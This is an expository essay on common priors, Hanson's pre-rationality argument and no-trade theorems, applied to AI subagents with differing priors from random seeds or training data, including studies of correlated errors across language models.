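Not all uncertainty about signals has this effect. In one standard family of examples, Acemoglu and colleagues found that disagreement lasts when the subagents' uncertainty about the signal rates has heavy tails, meaning large surprises are not too improbable, but disappears when the tails are thin, as in the normal distribution. They also proved that when the uncertainty is small, beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time, but may then separate again. Two networks that agree at one point in training may therefore disagree after more data.

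### What training never covers

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem covers only what the agents go on to observe. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that players in a game never learn what would have followed a move that nobody makes, so they can disagree about it forever. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the theorem to language-model agents that play the same game repeatedly. If no agent rules out what the others will actually do, each comes to predict the others accurately along the path that play takes, but not necessarily along other paths.

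Two networks that match closely on everything in the training data may still respond differently to an input unlike any of it. The attention study offers some indirect evidence. Among models that divide text into tokens in the same way as Pythia, the family to which the fifty runs belong, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on text with its words shuffled and 0.60 on random tokens. The comparison is not exact, because the scrambled texts covered fewer characters. A more realistic case than random tokens is a plan of a kind that no one has tried. Subagents might well differ about its rare outcomes, where even small differences in probability can support large bets.

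### Parts of one network

The common-prior description is weakest for parts of a single network, or for policies it has learned for different kinds of input. These share a training run and many weights, but no part holds a set of probabilities before it receives input. An observer can train a probe on a layer and call the probe's output the layer's belief. The layer's private information would then be whatever it has computed that the rest of the network does not use.

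Tsvilodub and colleagues found something like this in the flight model trained on true choices. They fed its decoded beliefs about the user into an explicit calculation of the best flight, which showed that the beliefs contained information the model's own recommendations didn't use. Copying in beliefs from the model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations improved its choices, but they were still worse than that model's, so it had worse beliefs and also used them less well.

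It would be a stretch to describe this as two subagents that disagree. The later layers may not use some of what the middle layers encode. The agreement theorem requires each part to know the other's estimate and what could have produced it, and the experiment gives no evidence that any part does. The probes may also have missed the beliefs the model acts on, because more accurate decoded beliefs were not associated with choices closer to the Bayesian's.

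Training also puts little pressure on the parts of a network to agree. It corrects a conflict between two parts only where the conflict makes the network's output worse. Two policies that never handle the same input could therefore encode incompatible beliefs about the world without affecting the training score.

### Shared mistakes are not a common prior

Separately trained models make many of the same mistakes, which might look like evidence of a common prior. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models with the same developer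 or architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had leading models from different companies judge pairs of answers and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models implied, although this rests on only 22 questions.

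None of these studies measures a common prior, which limits how beliefs can differ when evidence differs but doesn't determine whether mistakes coincide. Suppose A and B both start at 50% on every question, and each then sees the result of its own independent test, which is right 80% of the time. They share a prior and update perfectly, but they will favour different answers 32% of the time, and their mistakes will be independent. By contrast, copies of one model in separate chats have the same weights and so the same habitual errors, but the probabilities they give often don't fit any single distribution.

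Shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence that a judgment is correct. If every subagent overrates the same kind of method, they will agree about it and see no reason to bet, and even a subsidised market will settle on the wrong price. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A market could do better than the vote only if the models that were right were also more confident, or had a record that earned them larger stakes.

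Testing for a common prior takes a different kind of experiment, in which the subagents see different evidence. A researcher would ask each subagent for its probabilities before it reads anything and after each thing it might read, and how likely it thinks each of those readings is. The subagents would have a common prior only if one distribution could account for all their answers. Filbry and colleagues checked part of this by asking fresh copies about related events, but those copies had no private evidence.

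## Hanson's argument that agents who agree on where their priors came from must share them

Two subagents can end up with different priors just because their random seeds differed. Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that agents who know their priors differ for such a reason cannot consistently keep the difference. If they agree closely enough about where their priors came from, they must have the same priors. His argument relies on consistency between an agent's beliefs and its beliefs about its own origins, whereas some economists assume that rational agents with the same information have the same beliefs.

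If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that an experimenter had physically adjusted your brain to give you odd beliefs, it would probably be irrational to stay convinced. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives a similar case, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's general level of optimism by mashing the number pad. The AI learns well, but the setting still skews its view of anything it doesn't know.

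### Priors that could have been different

In a standard model, every agent's prior is the same in every state, so the priors are common knowledge and an agent can't assign probabilities to the ways it might have acquired its prior. Hanson solved this by placing the model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model is a pair (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state and p = (p₁, …, pₙ) lists each agent's prior. Each agent i has a pre-prior qᵢ, a probability distribution over these pairs, which can differ from the other agents' pre-priors. It represents what i would have believed, before it had any prior, about the facts and about which agent would get which prior.

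Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that for every event E and every assignment of priors that i considers possible,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

In other words, i's prior must be what i would get by starting from its pre-prior and learning which prior each agent received.

The right-hand side depends only on i's own prior. So under qᵢ, E is independent of the other agents' priors given i's prior. But i's own prior is informative about E, because agent i must believe that its prior would have given E a higher probability only in situations where E was more likely.

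Suppose i has prior P, j has prior P′, and i thinks E would have been just as likely if nature had swapped their priors. By the condition, the probability of E is P(E) under the actual assignment and P′(E) under the swapped one. These are equal by assumption, so P(E) = P′(E). The derivation uses only i's beliefs.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute this to different priors, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior has no such connection to the truth. They can't believe this if they think the difference comes from genes. The ordinary rules of inheritance apply equally to both astronomers, and the genes people inherit have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

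### A random seed

Suppose subagents A and B train on the same data, and a coin decides which random seed each one gets. If it lands heads, A ends up giving a new method a 60% chance of working and B gives it 40%. If it lands tails, these probabilities are swapped. The coin lands heads, and both subagents know how the procedure worked.

Hanson's condition requires A's pre-prior to give the method a 60% chance after heads and 40% after tails, because those are the priors A would have had. B's pre-prior must give 40% after heads and 60% after tails. The table compares these requirements with what one might learn about the method from the coin.

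| Relation between coin and method | Chance it works after heads | Chance it works after tails | A's condition | B's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | same as after tails | same as after heads | fails | fails |
| Heads likelier if the method works | 60% | 40% | holds | fails |
| Heads likelier if the method fails | 40% | 60% | fails | holds |

For the middle row, suppose the method is equally likely to work or fail, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time if it works and 40% if it fails. Then heads and success occur together with probability 0.30, and heads and failure with probability 0.20, so the chance of success after heads is 60%.

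If both subagents know that the coin is unrelated to the method, each can satisfy the condition only with a prior that would have been the same whichever way the coin landed. The condition doesn't determine the value of this prior. The symmetry suggests 50%, but 55% would also satisfy the condition.

If both know that heads is more likely when the method works, the coin is evidence, and B should also be at 60% after heads. A seed could provide this kind of evidence if it determined which old test records each subagent trained on. Hanson would treat such a difference as a difference in information, not in priors.

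For both subagents to keep their priors, A would have to believe the middle row and B the last row, each thinking that its own seed was the one that tracked the truth. This is the origin dispute in Hanson's title. Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that most human disagreement comes from random influences combined with priors like these, under which each person believes he reasons better than others. People seem to disapprove of such priors in others.

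The derivation assumes the swap could have happened. If the designer was always going to give A 60% and B 40%, a pre-prior of 60% satisfies A's condition and a pre-prior of 40% satisfies B's. The agents can then agree completely about how they got their priors and still disagree about the method.

### Whether an agent has reason to comply

In 2009 Wei Dai wrote two posts on the forum LessWrong about a robot whose programmer flips a coin to choose its prior. If the coin is unrelated to the facts, the robot can't satisfy the condition, for the reason given above. Hanson advised changing the prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai replied that this might change nothing. Suppose A gives the method 60%, and its pre-prior also gives the method 60% whatever the coin shows. The condition then holds in A's actual situation and would fail only if the coin had landed tails, so A finds no reason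 to revise its 60%.

Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agreed with Hanson that something is wrong with a robot that keeps such a prior, even though it breaks no law of probability. But he also thought that Dai had found a real gap. Hanson allows the condition to depend on background knowledge K, such as knowledge of how genes or seeds work:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ, K) = pᵢ(E | K).

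However, an agent has to learn K, and Hanson doesn't say what kind of prior would lead it to discard the arbitrary part of its beliefs after learning K. Demski imagined a robot whose beliefs cosmic rays sometimes alter. Its designers could choose its probabilities so that it would repair itself when it saw evidence of a hit, unless the damage was too great. A designer could try to do the same for seeds, but nobody has worked out how to do it in general.

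Hanson answered that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to demand, and that progress comes from finding one constraint at a time. A reply in the same discussion compared his paper to Nash's original proposal of an equilibrium for games, which didn't need to explain how players would reach it. The reply added that if nobody could ever explain how agents become pre-rational, this failure would eventually count against the pre-rationality condition.

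Dai suggested that the two possible versions of the robot could reason their way to a compromise. Because their situations are symmetrical, each can infer that if it moved to 50%, the other would too. The same reasoning favors A and B moving together. If A's 60% is correct, A's forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24 and B's has 0.28, an average of 0.26. If both forecast 50%, the average is 0.25. The result is the same by B's probabilities, so each prefers the joint move if it cares equally about both errors, though neither would want to move alone. But this works for any two different probabilities, so it supports compromise in general and doesn't show that their origins matter.

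Dai also objected that if an agent should treat its prior as something it learned about its creation, perhaps it should treat its utility function the same way. Agents with a common origin would then have to share their aims too, which Dai considered absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so a change in the agent alone is a reason to distrust a change in its beliefs but not a change in its values. This reply doesn't help with subagents like those Lee and colleagues describe, which favour whatever they expect, because giving them a common prior would also give them common aims.

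A harder case for Hanson came up in the comments on Dai's first post. A careful builder wins an AI construction kit in a lottery and builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If a superstitious builder had won the kit, the AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Hanson's condition requires the first AI to believe that the ticket would then really have had a 1 in 10 chance, but it seems sensible to say that the other AI would have been wrong. Hanson accepted that the first AI fails his condition. He explained that he wanted to show that people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, don't agree to disagree. The condition is therefore plausible only for priors that the agent considers equally sound. A subagent whose training went well need not defer to the one it would have become if training had broken down.

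Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more generally. His essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* starts from the belief that the Sun will rise tomorrow and traces the reasons for it back to Occam's razor, which is itself supported by its past success. According to the discussion under Demski's post, Yudkowsky concludes that you needn't abandon a prior just because a biased process produced it, since no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps. This is convincing when the bias affects everything the agent could use to judge it, but less so for a seed, because A can judge the seed's influence using its other beliefs, including that seeds have nothing to do with whether methods work.

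Even then, it isn't obvious that the average prior is better than your own. One participant in the discussion imagined people who set every prior by rolling a die and dividing by ten, and saw no point in replacing one worthless number with the average, 0.35. Another replied that averaging removes the random variation and leaves the bias unchanged. Here, it lowers the expected squared error by about 0.03, whatever the truth is. Yudkowsky has argued that squared error may be the wrong measure, but the reduction holds for any convex measure, one that penalises each further step away from the truth at least as much as the last.

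Hanson restated his argument in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018). He argued that someone who learned that a brain probe had just altered her prior at random would probably want to undo the change. In his summary, an agent with an unusual prior must believe "my prior had special origins", and the easy way to avoid believing this is to have common priors. The probe's victim has an earlier prior to return to, but a subagent that got its prior from a random seed never had any other beliefs about that method, so it would have to work out a replacement.

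### Whether a prior stage means anything

No agent holds a pre-prior, and Demski doubted that a rule stated in terms of pre-priors could persuade an agent that has none. The same doubt had come up earlier about ordinary priors. In 1987 Aumann argued that Bayesian players with a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which each player's action is best given her information. Faruk Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that a prior can mean two things and neither meaning supports Aumann's conclusion.

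The prior might be what the agents actually believed at an earlier time, before any of them had private information. Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that nothing then guarantees that these beliefs were the same. Or the agents might have only their current beliefs about the facts, about each other's beliefs, and so on. The other states in the model are then just a way of writing these beliefs down, and the prior is a by-product of the notation.

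Aumann replied in the same year that the prior stage can be hypothetical. He assumed that agents with the same information have the same probabilities and that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. If all private information were removed, everyone would have the same probabilities. If the information were then returned to one agent at a time, each would condition that same distribution on what it learned, so the agents have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the assumption about agents with the same information just restates the common prior. Hanson tried to give an agent that lacks a common prior a reason to adopt one, which Aumann's theorem doesn't do.

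Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, showed that a common prior can be meaningful even if there was no earlier stage. They used an example of Gul's. In a version with subagents, A knows whether the method works, while B doesn't and gives it either a 40% or a 50% chance. Whether or not the method works, A thinks B is equally likely to hold either estimate. All of this is common knowledge.

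No common prior fits these beliefs. According to A, B's estimate is unrelated to whether the method works, so under a common prior B would have to give the same probability in both cases. Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't detect the conflict, because there is no uncertain event for which both subagents' probabilities are common knowledge. But consider a quantity with these values:

| Method | B gives 40% | B gives 50% |
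|---|---|---|
| Works | 0 | 22 |
| Fails | 20 | 2 |

A always expects 11 and B always expects 12, and both facts are common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring proved that, for two agents, a weak form of the common prior assumption is equivalent to having no such conflict in any aspect of their beliefs. The assumption can therefore be understood entirely in terms of current beliefs.

An observer would find it hard to detect a missing common prior by asking agents about their current beliefs. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, studied agents with different priors that agree on which states are possible. He proved that for any fixed number of levels of beliefs about beliefs, some model with a common prior matches their beliefs exactly at those levels. The conflict in Gul's example appears only when the number of levels is infinite.

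### Subagents that know how they were trained

Separately trained subagents avoid part of Gul's objection because they have a prior stage. A designer can save each model's weights before it reads anything at work, then load them later and question the model. The models' priors may still differ at that stage. Competing tendencies inside one network have no such stage, so Hanson's argument is hard to state for them.

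The argument is strongest for differences due only to the random seed. Subagents that know a difference came from the seed should not let it affect their probabilities, but knowing this doesn't tell them what they would have believed under another seed. The designer could train several runs and give every subagent the average of the runs' probabilities, which would be 50% in the example. Copies of one model whose answers depend on a prompt's wording could do something similar themselves by answering several versions and averaging. Cowen and Hanson recommend this for people, since a truth-seeker who doesn't know which frame of mind is most reliable should average over many.

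Subagents trained on different data should pool what they learned rather than simply average their estimates, because the estimates differ partly due to evidence. If A saw ten times as many test records as B, an equal average would give B's estimate too much weight. To pool what they learned, each needs to know how the other's training would have changed its own estimates.

A designer might also make one subagent pessimistic on purpose so that it looks harder for faults. If the designer would have done this whatever the facts were, the subagent's pessimism is not evidence about any particular plan, and the subagent could search just as hard while reporting a corrected probability. But Hanson's condition doesn't require the correction, because there was no chance that the subagent would have had a different prior.

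The argument also doesn't rule out errors that all the subagents share. Hanson wrote that a prior may not violate his condition if it depends on attitudes common to a whole species. Similarly, if the same data make every training run overrate a kind of method, averaging over seeds gives the subagents a common prior that still overrates it.

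## How far different priors make disagreement and betting possible

Suppose A and B keep the priors they got from their random seeds, so A gives the new method a 60% chance of working and B gives it 40%. They have seen the same evidence, and both know all of this. Each has 50 units of compute, and a unit is worth the same to each subagent whether or not the method works. They stake 10 units each at even odds, A on success and B on failure. A expects to gain (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 units, and so does B, by its own probabilities. Each therefore expects to end up with 52 units, which makes 104 in total, but the system will have 100 whatever happens.

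When subagents share a prior, each treats the other's willingness to bet as evidence, and they end up not betting. Here B already knows that A is more confident, so B learns nothing new from A's willingness to bet. If the subagents are risk-neutral, only their budgets limit the size of the bet, and with all 100 units at stake, each would expect to gain 10.

### The converse of the no-trade theorem

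Some subagents with different priors have nothing to bet on. The no-trade theorem shows that a common prior prevents speculative bets, and its converse identifies exactly which beliefs prevent them. Stephen Morris proved the converse in his 1991 thesis and published it in 1994, and Yossi Feinberg found it independently in 1996. Morris (2020) recounts this history in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* and adds that a 1990 paper by Nau and McCardle had already implied the result.

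The theorem assumes risk-neutral subagents and a finite number of states. A trade gives each subagent a gain or a loss in every state. It is feasible if the subagents' gains and losses add up to zero or less in every state. It is acceptable if no subagent expects to lose, whatever it has observed, and at least one expects to gain after some observation. By the theorem, no trade is both feasible and acceptable exactly when the subagents' posteriors can be derived from a common prior that gives positive probability to everything any of them might observe.

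One half of the proof repeats the averaging argument. An acceptable trade would give the subagents a positive total gain when averaged over such a prior, and feasibility rules that out.

The other half uses linear duality. A feasible and acceptable trade has to satisfy one linear inequality for each cell of each subagent and one for each state. By a result called Farkas' lemma, if no trade satisfies them all, there are weights that prove it: multiply each inequality by its weight, add them, and the result is a contradiction. Write λᵢ(c) for the weight on subagent i's cell c, and φ(ω) for the weight on state ω. The unknown gains cancel out of the sum only if

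λᵢ(c) × pᵢ(ω | c) = φ(ω)

for every subagent i and every state ω in its cell c, where pᵢ(ω | c) is i's posterior for that state. Rescale the weights so that the φ(ω) add up to 1. Then φ is a probability distribution, λᵢ(c) is the probability it gives to the cell, and the equation is Bayes' rule. So the weights that prove there is no bet are themselves a common prior.

*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives the theorem a geometric form. With three states, every probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and more states need more dimensions. A subagent's posterior in each of its cells is one of these points. The priors that could have produced these posteriors are all the weighted averages of the points, which form a segment or a larger convex shape. A common prior is a point that lies in every subagent's shape.

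If two shapes have no point in common, a straight line or flat surface separates them. Its equation assigns a number g to each state and gives a constant c, with A's expectation of g above c in every one of A's cells and B's below c in every one of B's. Both therefore expect to gain from a contract under which B pays A g − c. In the opening example, the shapes are single points at 60% and 40%, and separating them at 50% gives the bet at even odds.

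### Differences that do no harm

The theorem depends on the subagents' posteriors. In the earlier five-state example, A learns from a pilot run whether the method is fast or slow. Suppose B's prior still gives each state a probability of 0.2, but A's gives 0.3 to each of the two fast states, 0.1 to each of the two slow ones and 0.2 to a crash. Before the run, A gives a fast result a 60% chance and B gives it 40%, so they have the same reason to bet on the speed as they did to bet on the method in the opening example.

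After the run, they have nothing to bet on. A gives the method a 50% chance whether the pilot was fast or slow, as it would have with B's prior, so both subagents' posteriors are consistent with B's prior. A's opinion about how often pilots are fast stopped mattering once A saw the pilot, while B's still matters because B has not seen it. More generally, the theorem does not restrict a subagent's prior beliefs about what it will itself observe.

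Hellman and Pintér (2024) give a similar pair of priors in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* and conclude that "posteriors are prior to priors". Whether different priors cause betting can therefore depend on when the subagents first have a chance to trade. A designer who lets them trade only after they have read their files will remove some bets without changing any subagent's beliefs.

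Asking the subagents about each other's estimates is another way to find out whether a common prior fits. One chain of expectations starts from B's estimate: A is asked what it expects that estimate to be, then B is asked what it expects A's answer to be, and so on. The other chain starts from A's estimate. In a second result from 1998, Samet proved that a common prior exists if and only if the two chains have the same limit for every quantity. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman, 2007) builds on this result. In the original five-state example, B's estimate is 1/3 without a certificate and 1 with one. A expects that estimate to be 1/3 after a fast pilot and 2/3 after a slow one. Without a certificate, B expects A's answer to be 4/9. A's next answers are 4/9 after a fast pilot and 5/9 after a slow one, and the chain converges to 1/2. The chain that starts from A's estimate is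 at 1/2 immediately.

Hellman showed that if it is common knowledge what each of two subagents expects a quantity to be, their expectations differ by exactly as much as the two limits do. Subagents with different priors may still have equal limits for some quantities, and they can't have common knowledge of a disagreement about those. For example, two subagents with no private information might disagree about whether a method will work but both put a 10% chance on it damaging something, in which case they could bet on whether it works but not on whether it does damage.

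### What an outsider can earn

In the opening example, an outsider could buy a share that pays 1 unit if the method works from B for 0.40 and sell it to A for 0.60, keeping 0.20 whatever happened. Hellman and Pintér prove a general version in which the subagents may have private information and the outsider has none. If no common prior fits the subagents' posteriors, the outsider can design bets that no subagent expects to lose on and that the outsider expects to profit from, whatever its own beliefs. In a related result, Morris (2020) shows that if one party has no private information, the only possible common prior is the one that party already holds.

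Private information can make it hard to tell whether different priors have created an opportunity to bet, because two subagents who share a prior may still reach different estimates. Suppose A and B both start at 50% on a claim. A runs a test that is right three quarters of the time, and B has a checker that reports the truth only when A's test was wrong and is otherwise silent. When the test is negative, A is at 25% and B averages 62.5%. When it is positive, A is at 75% and B averages 37.5%. B's estimate moves in the opposite direction from A's on average, even though both updated correctly from the same prior. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) gives this case and proves that the covariance between two subagents' estimates can't be more negative when they share a prior of 50%.

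They also showed how to recognise estimates that no common prior could produce. In one of their examples, two subagents answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and their estimates occur in these pairs:

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 47.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 47.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Each subagent's estimates average 50%, so neither looks biased. But B estimates 50% in exactly the cases where A estimates 22.5% or 75%. In those cases, the answer is yes 50% of the time if B's probabilities are correct and about 50.13% of the time if A's are. A mediator could make a small average profit, without knowing any of the answers, by buying shares from B in those cases and selling them to A at each subagent's own estimate. For two subagents and a yes-or-no question, Arieli and colleagues report that the frequencies are compatible with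 a common prior if and only if no mediator can make such a profit. A designer can therefore test for a common prior using only a log of paired estimates, but the log must cover many questions, since the discrepancy in this example is about an eighth of a percentage point.

### Risk aversion and private signals

The converse theorem becomes less strict if the subagents can't make every kind of contract. Morris (2020) considers bets in which each subagent's payment can depend only on the facts and on its own signal. To rule these out, the subagents need only agree with an uninformed outsider about how likely each fact is given each subagent's own signal. They may disagree about what the others have seen. In Gul's example, A knows whether the method works and B's estimate is either 40% or 50%. The profitable bet depended on both B's estimate and whether the method works, so A and B would have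 no bet to make if such contracts were unavailable.

A contract can also fail because one party can't verify the outcome. Suppose A gives a 60% chance, and B a 40% chance, that a log only B can read will record a fault. They would bet on this if the log were public. But if B's report is A's only evidence of what the log contains, B will report whichever result pays it more, so A will decline. Morris's *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994) identifies which differences in beliefs lead to trade when contracts must give agents a reason to report honestly, and which do when signals become public. Most of the paper concerns risk-averse agents, for whom it proves a tight converse to Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, which requires only concordant beliefs.

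Different priors don't stop subagents from worrying about what the other side knows. Return to the opening bet, and suppose A thinks there is a chance q that B has already seen how the method turned out. If B hasn't, A expects to gain 2 units. If B has, it will accept the bet only when the method fails, which A thinks is 40% likely, and A will then lose 10. So A expects to gain

2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q,

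and it declines once q is above one third. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, shows that when two people have different priors and each may know something the other doesn't, each will bet on the event at good enough odds and against it at good enough odds, but will refuse both bets at some odds in between. Private information can therefore reduce betting that different priors would otherwise cause.

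*Disagreement, Information, and Trade* considers traders with different priors who can write detailed contracts and whose gains and losses add up to zero. It finds that when they bet with each other, their disagreement, not their private information, determines which side each takes.

### Securities that rule out open disagreement

A designer who can't make subagents' priors agree may be able to choose what they trade instead. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* gives a condition, called threshold verifiability, that rules out common knowledge of different valuations whatever the agents' priors. The condition depends only on what the agents can observe.

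The condition holds trivially if the security has the same value throughout the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Otherwise, some agent must have two cells inside that larger cell, one where the security's value is always below a threshold x and one where it is always above x. The agent doesn't have to know which side of x the value is on in every state, or in the true one.

Suppose a security pays the number of units of compute a method would save, which could be 0, 10, 20 or 30. A runs a test that shows whether the number is in {0, 10} or {20, 30}. Whatever its prior, A's estimate is at most 10 after one result and at least 20 after the other, so B can't know the estimate without knowing the result. A and B therefore can't have common knowledge of a disagreement about the security's value unless the result becomes common knowledge.

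Suppose A's test distinguishes {0, 20} from {10, 30}, and B's distinguishes {0, 30} from {10, 20}. Neither test separates savings above a threshold from savings below it.

| True saving | Values A considers possible | A's estimate | Values B considers possible | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 20 | 12 | 0 or 30 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 or 30 | 12 | 10 or 20 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 or 20 | 12 | 10 or 20 | 18 |
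| 30 | 10 or 30 | 12 | 0 or 30 | 18 |

A has these estimates if it assigns a 60% chance to 20 in its first cell and a 10% chance to 30 in its second. B has them if it assigns a 60% chance to 30 in its first cell and an 80% chance to 20 in its second. Both estimates are then common knowledge. A is willing to sell the security at 15 and B is willing to buy it, and each expects to gain 3 units, although combining the two test results would reveal the exact saving.

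The same construction proves the converse. If no threshold separates any of an agent's cells, the ranges of values in its cells overlap. One can then choose a prior that gives the agent the same estimate in every cell, and choose a different estimate for another agent. This half of the theorem assumes that the security pays a different amount in each state.

The guarantee rules out common knowledge of two different exact estimates, but subagents can still agree on a bet without knowing each other's estimates. Suppose A uses its first test, which distinguishes {0, 10} from {20, 30}, and gives 10 a 95% chance when the result is low. A then values the security at 9.5 after a low result and at 20 or more after a high one. B has no test, gives 0 an 80% chance, and values the security at 3.5. Whatever the test shows, A wants to buy at a price of 6 and B wants to sell. It is common knowledge that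 both expect to gain, even though the security is threshold verifiable.

### Prior distance

Morris's theorem determines whether a bet exists, and Hellman showed how large its expected gains can be. The prior distance δ between subagents A and B is defined using the two closest priors, one that fits A's posteriors and one that fits B's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two priors over all the states. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when a common prior exists. In the opening example, the priors differ by 0.2 on success and by 0.2 on failure, so δ = 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2.

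Hellman proved that if no subagent can win or lose more than M units, it can't be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than δM. To see why, let f be the payment to A in each state, and suppose that both subagents always expect to gain more than δM. Then the expected values of f under their two closest priors differ by more than 2δM. But the absolute differences between these priors add up to 2δ, and the absolute value of f is never more than M, so the expected values can differ by at most 2δM. The bound still holds if M is redefined as half the gap between a subagent's best and worst outcomes, and with this M some bet always reaches it. In the opening example, M is 10 under either definition, and each subagent expects to gain exactly the bound, 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Similarly, if two subagents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ.

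When the distance δ is tiny, a worthwhile bet requires enormous stakes. Hellman gives the example of a distance below one billionth, where two people who each hope to gain more than a few pennies may have to risk billions of dollars. In an earlier version of the paper, Hellman also points out that a transaction cost has the same effect as a smaller difference in beliefs. If the system charged each subagent more than δM for a bet, no bet with stakes up to M could appeal to both.

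With n subagents, δ is the smallest possible total difference between their priors and a single distribution, divided by n. If a third subagent, C, joins A and B and gives the method a 50% chance, δ falls from 0.2 to about 0.13, because the differences from 50% add up to 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. A and B can still make their original bet, but if C also has to gain, the same total expected gain has to be split among three subagents.

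Further information can't increase δ. When a subagent's cells split, each old posterior is a weighted average of new ones, so any prior that fit the old posteriors also fits the new ones. The set of fitting priors therefore grows or stays the same, and enlarging these sets can't increase the distance between them.

Suppose A and B have different priors in the matching-bits example. Each still sees one bit, but A thinks the bits match one time in three, and B thinks two times in three.

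| A's bit | B's bit | A's prior | B's prior | A common prior that fits if A sometimes sees both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 8/15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/15 |

At first, A puts the probability of a match at 1/3 and B puts it at 2/3 whatever they see, δ is 1/3, and they will bet on a match. Now suppose that whenever A's bit is 1, A also sees B's bit. The last column then gives a common prior that fits both subagents' posteriors, though neither ever held it and it depends on what A can see. The bet also unravels, as it would under a common prior. If A is willing to bet against a match, B can rule out both bits being 1, because A would have seen that they match. So if B's bit is 1, the bits must differ, and B refuses. If B accepts, A therefore knows that B's bit is 0. If A's bit is also 0, the bits match and A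 refuses. A is then willing to bet only when its bit is 1 and it already knows that the bits differ, so B refuses too.

Hellman also showed that a common prior must exist once information has improved through at most (n − 1)S − K + 1 further splits, where n is the number of subagents, S the number of states and K the total number of cells at the start. In the matching-bits example, this limit is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. It doesn't depend on how different the subagents' beliefs were at first.

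### Nearly equal priors and rare events

Hellman's bound suggests that small differences in priors matter little, but Bach and Perea reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*. In their example, Alice gives state 1 a tiny probability ε, state 2 zero probability and state 3 the rest. Bob swaps the probabilities of states 1 and 2. Both know whether state 3 has occurred but can't tell states 1 and 2 apart. If state 1 occurs, Alice is certain of state 1 and Bob is certain of state 2. These posteriors are common knowledge, even though the priors can be arbitrarily close.

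The probabilities of zero aren't essential. Suppose that A and B both give an unusual kind of plan a one-in-a-million chance of coming up. If it does, A gives a 99% chance that the plan is safe, and B gives a 1% chance. They agree about everything else. Their prior probabilities for any event differ by less than one in a million. But once both know the plan has come up, they can bet 10 units at even odds on whether it is safe, and each expects to gain 9.8 units.

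An inequality connects the two conclusions. Let d be the largest difference between two subagents' priors over all events, and let r be the prior probability one of them gives to an event that both then publicly observe. After the observation, their probabilities for any claim can differ by at most d ÷ r. If d is 0.001, the gap is at most 0.01 after an event with a one-in-ten chance. After an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the gap. In the example of the unusual plan, d is 0.98 millionths and r is one millionth, so the bound is 0.98, which is the subagents' actual gap.

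Hellman's distance gives the same answer if one calculates it within a single cell of the meet, as Hellman does. In the cell that contains the unusual plan, δ is 0.98. Over all states together, δ is 0, because a distribution that gives the unusual plan no probability fits both subagents' posteriors everywhere else and doesn't constrain them under that plan. Hellman and Pintér make the same distinction for common priors. A common prior that gives some cells no probability still rules out bets that appeal to everyone in every state. Ruling out bets that become common knowledge only in some states requires a common prior that gives positive probability to every self-contained group of states, such as a cell of the meet.

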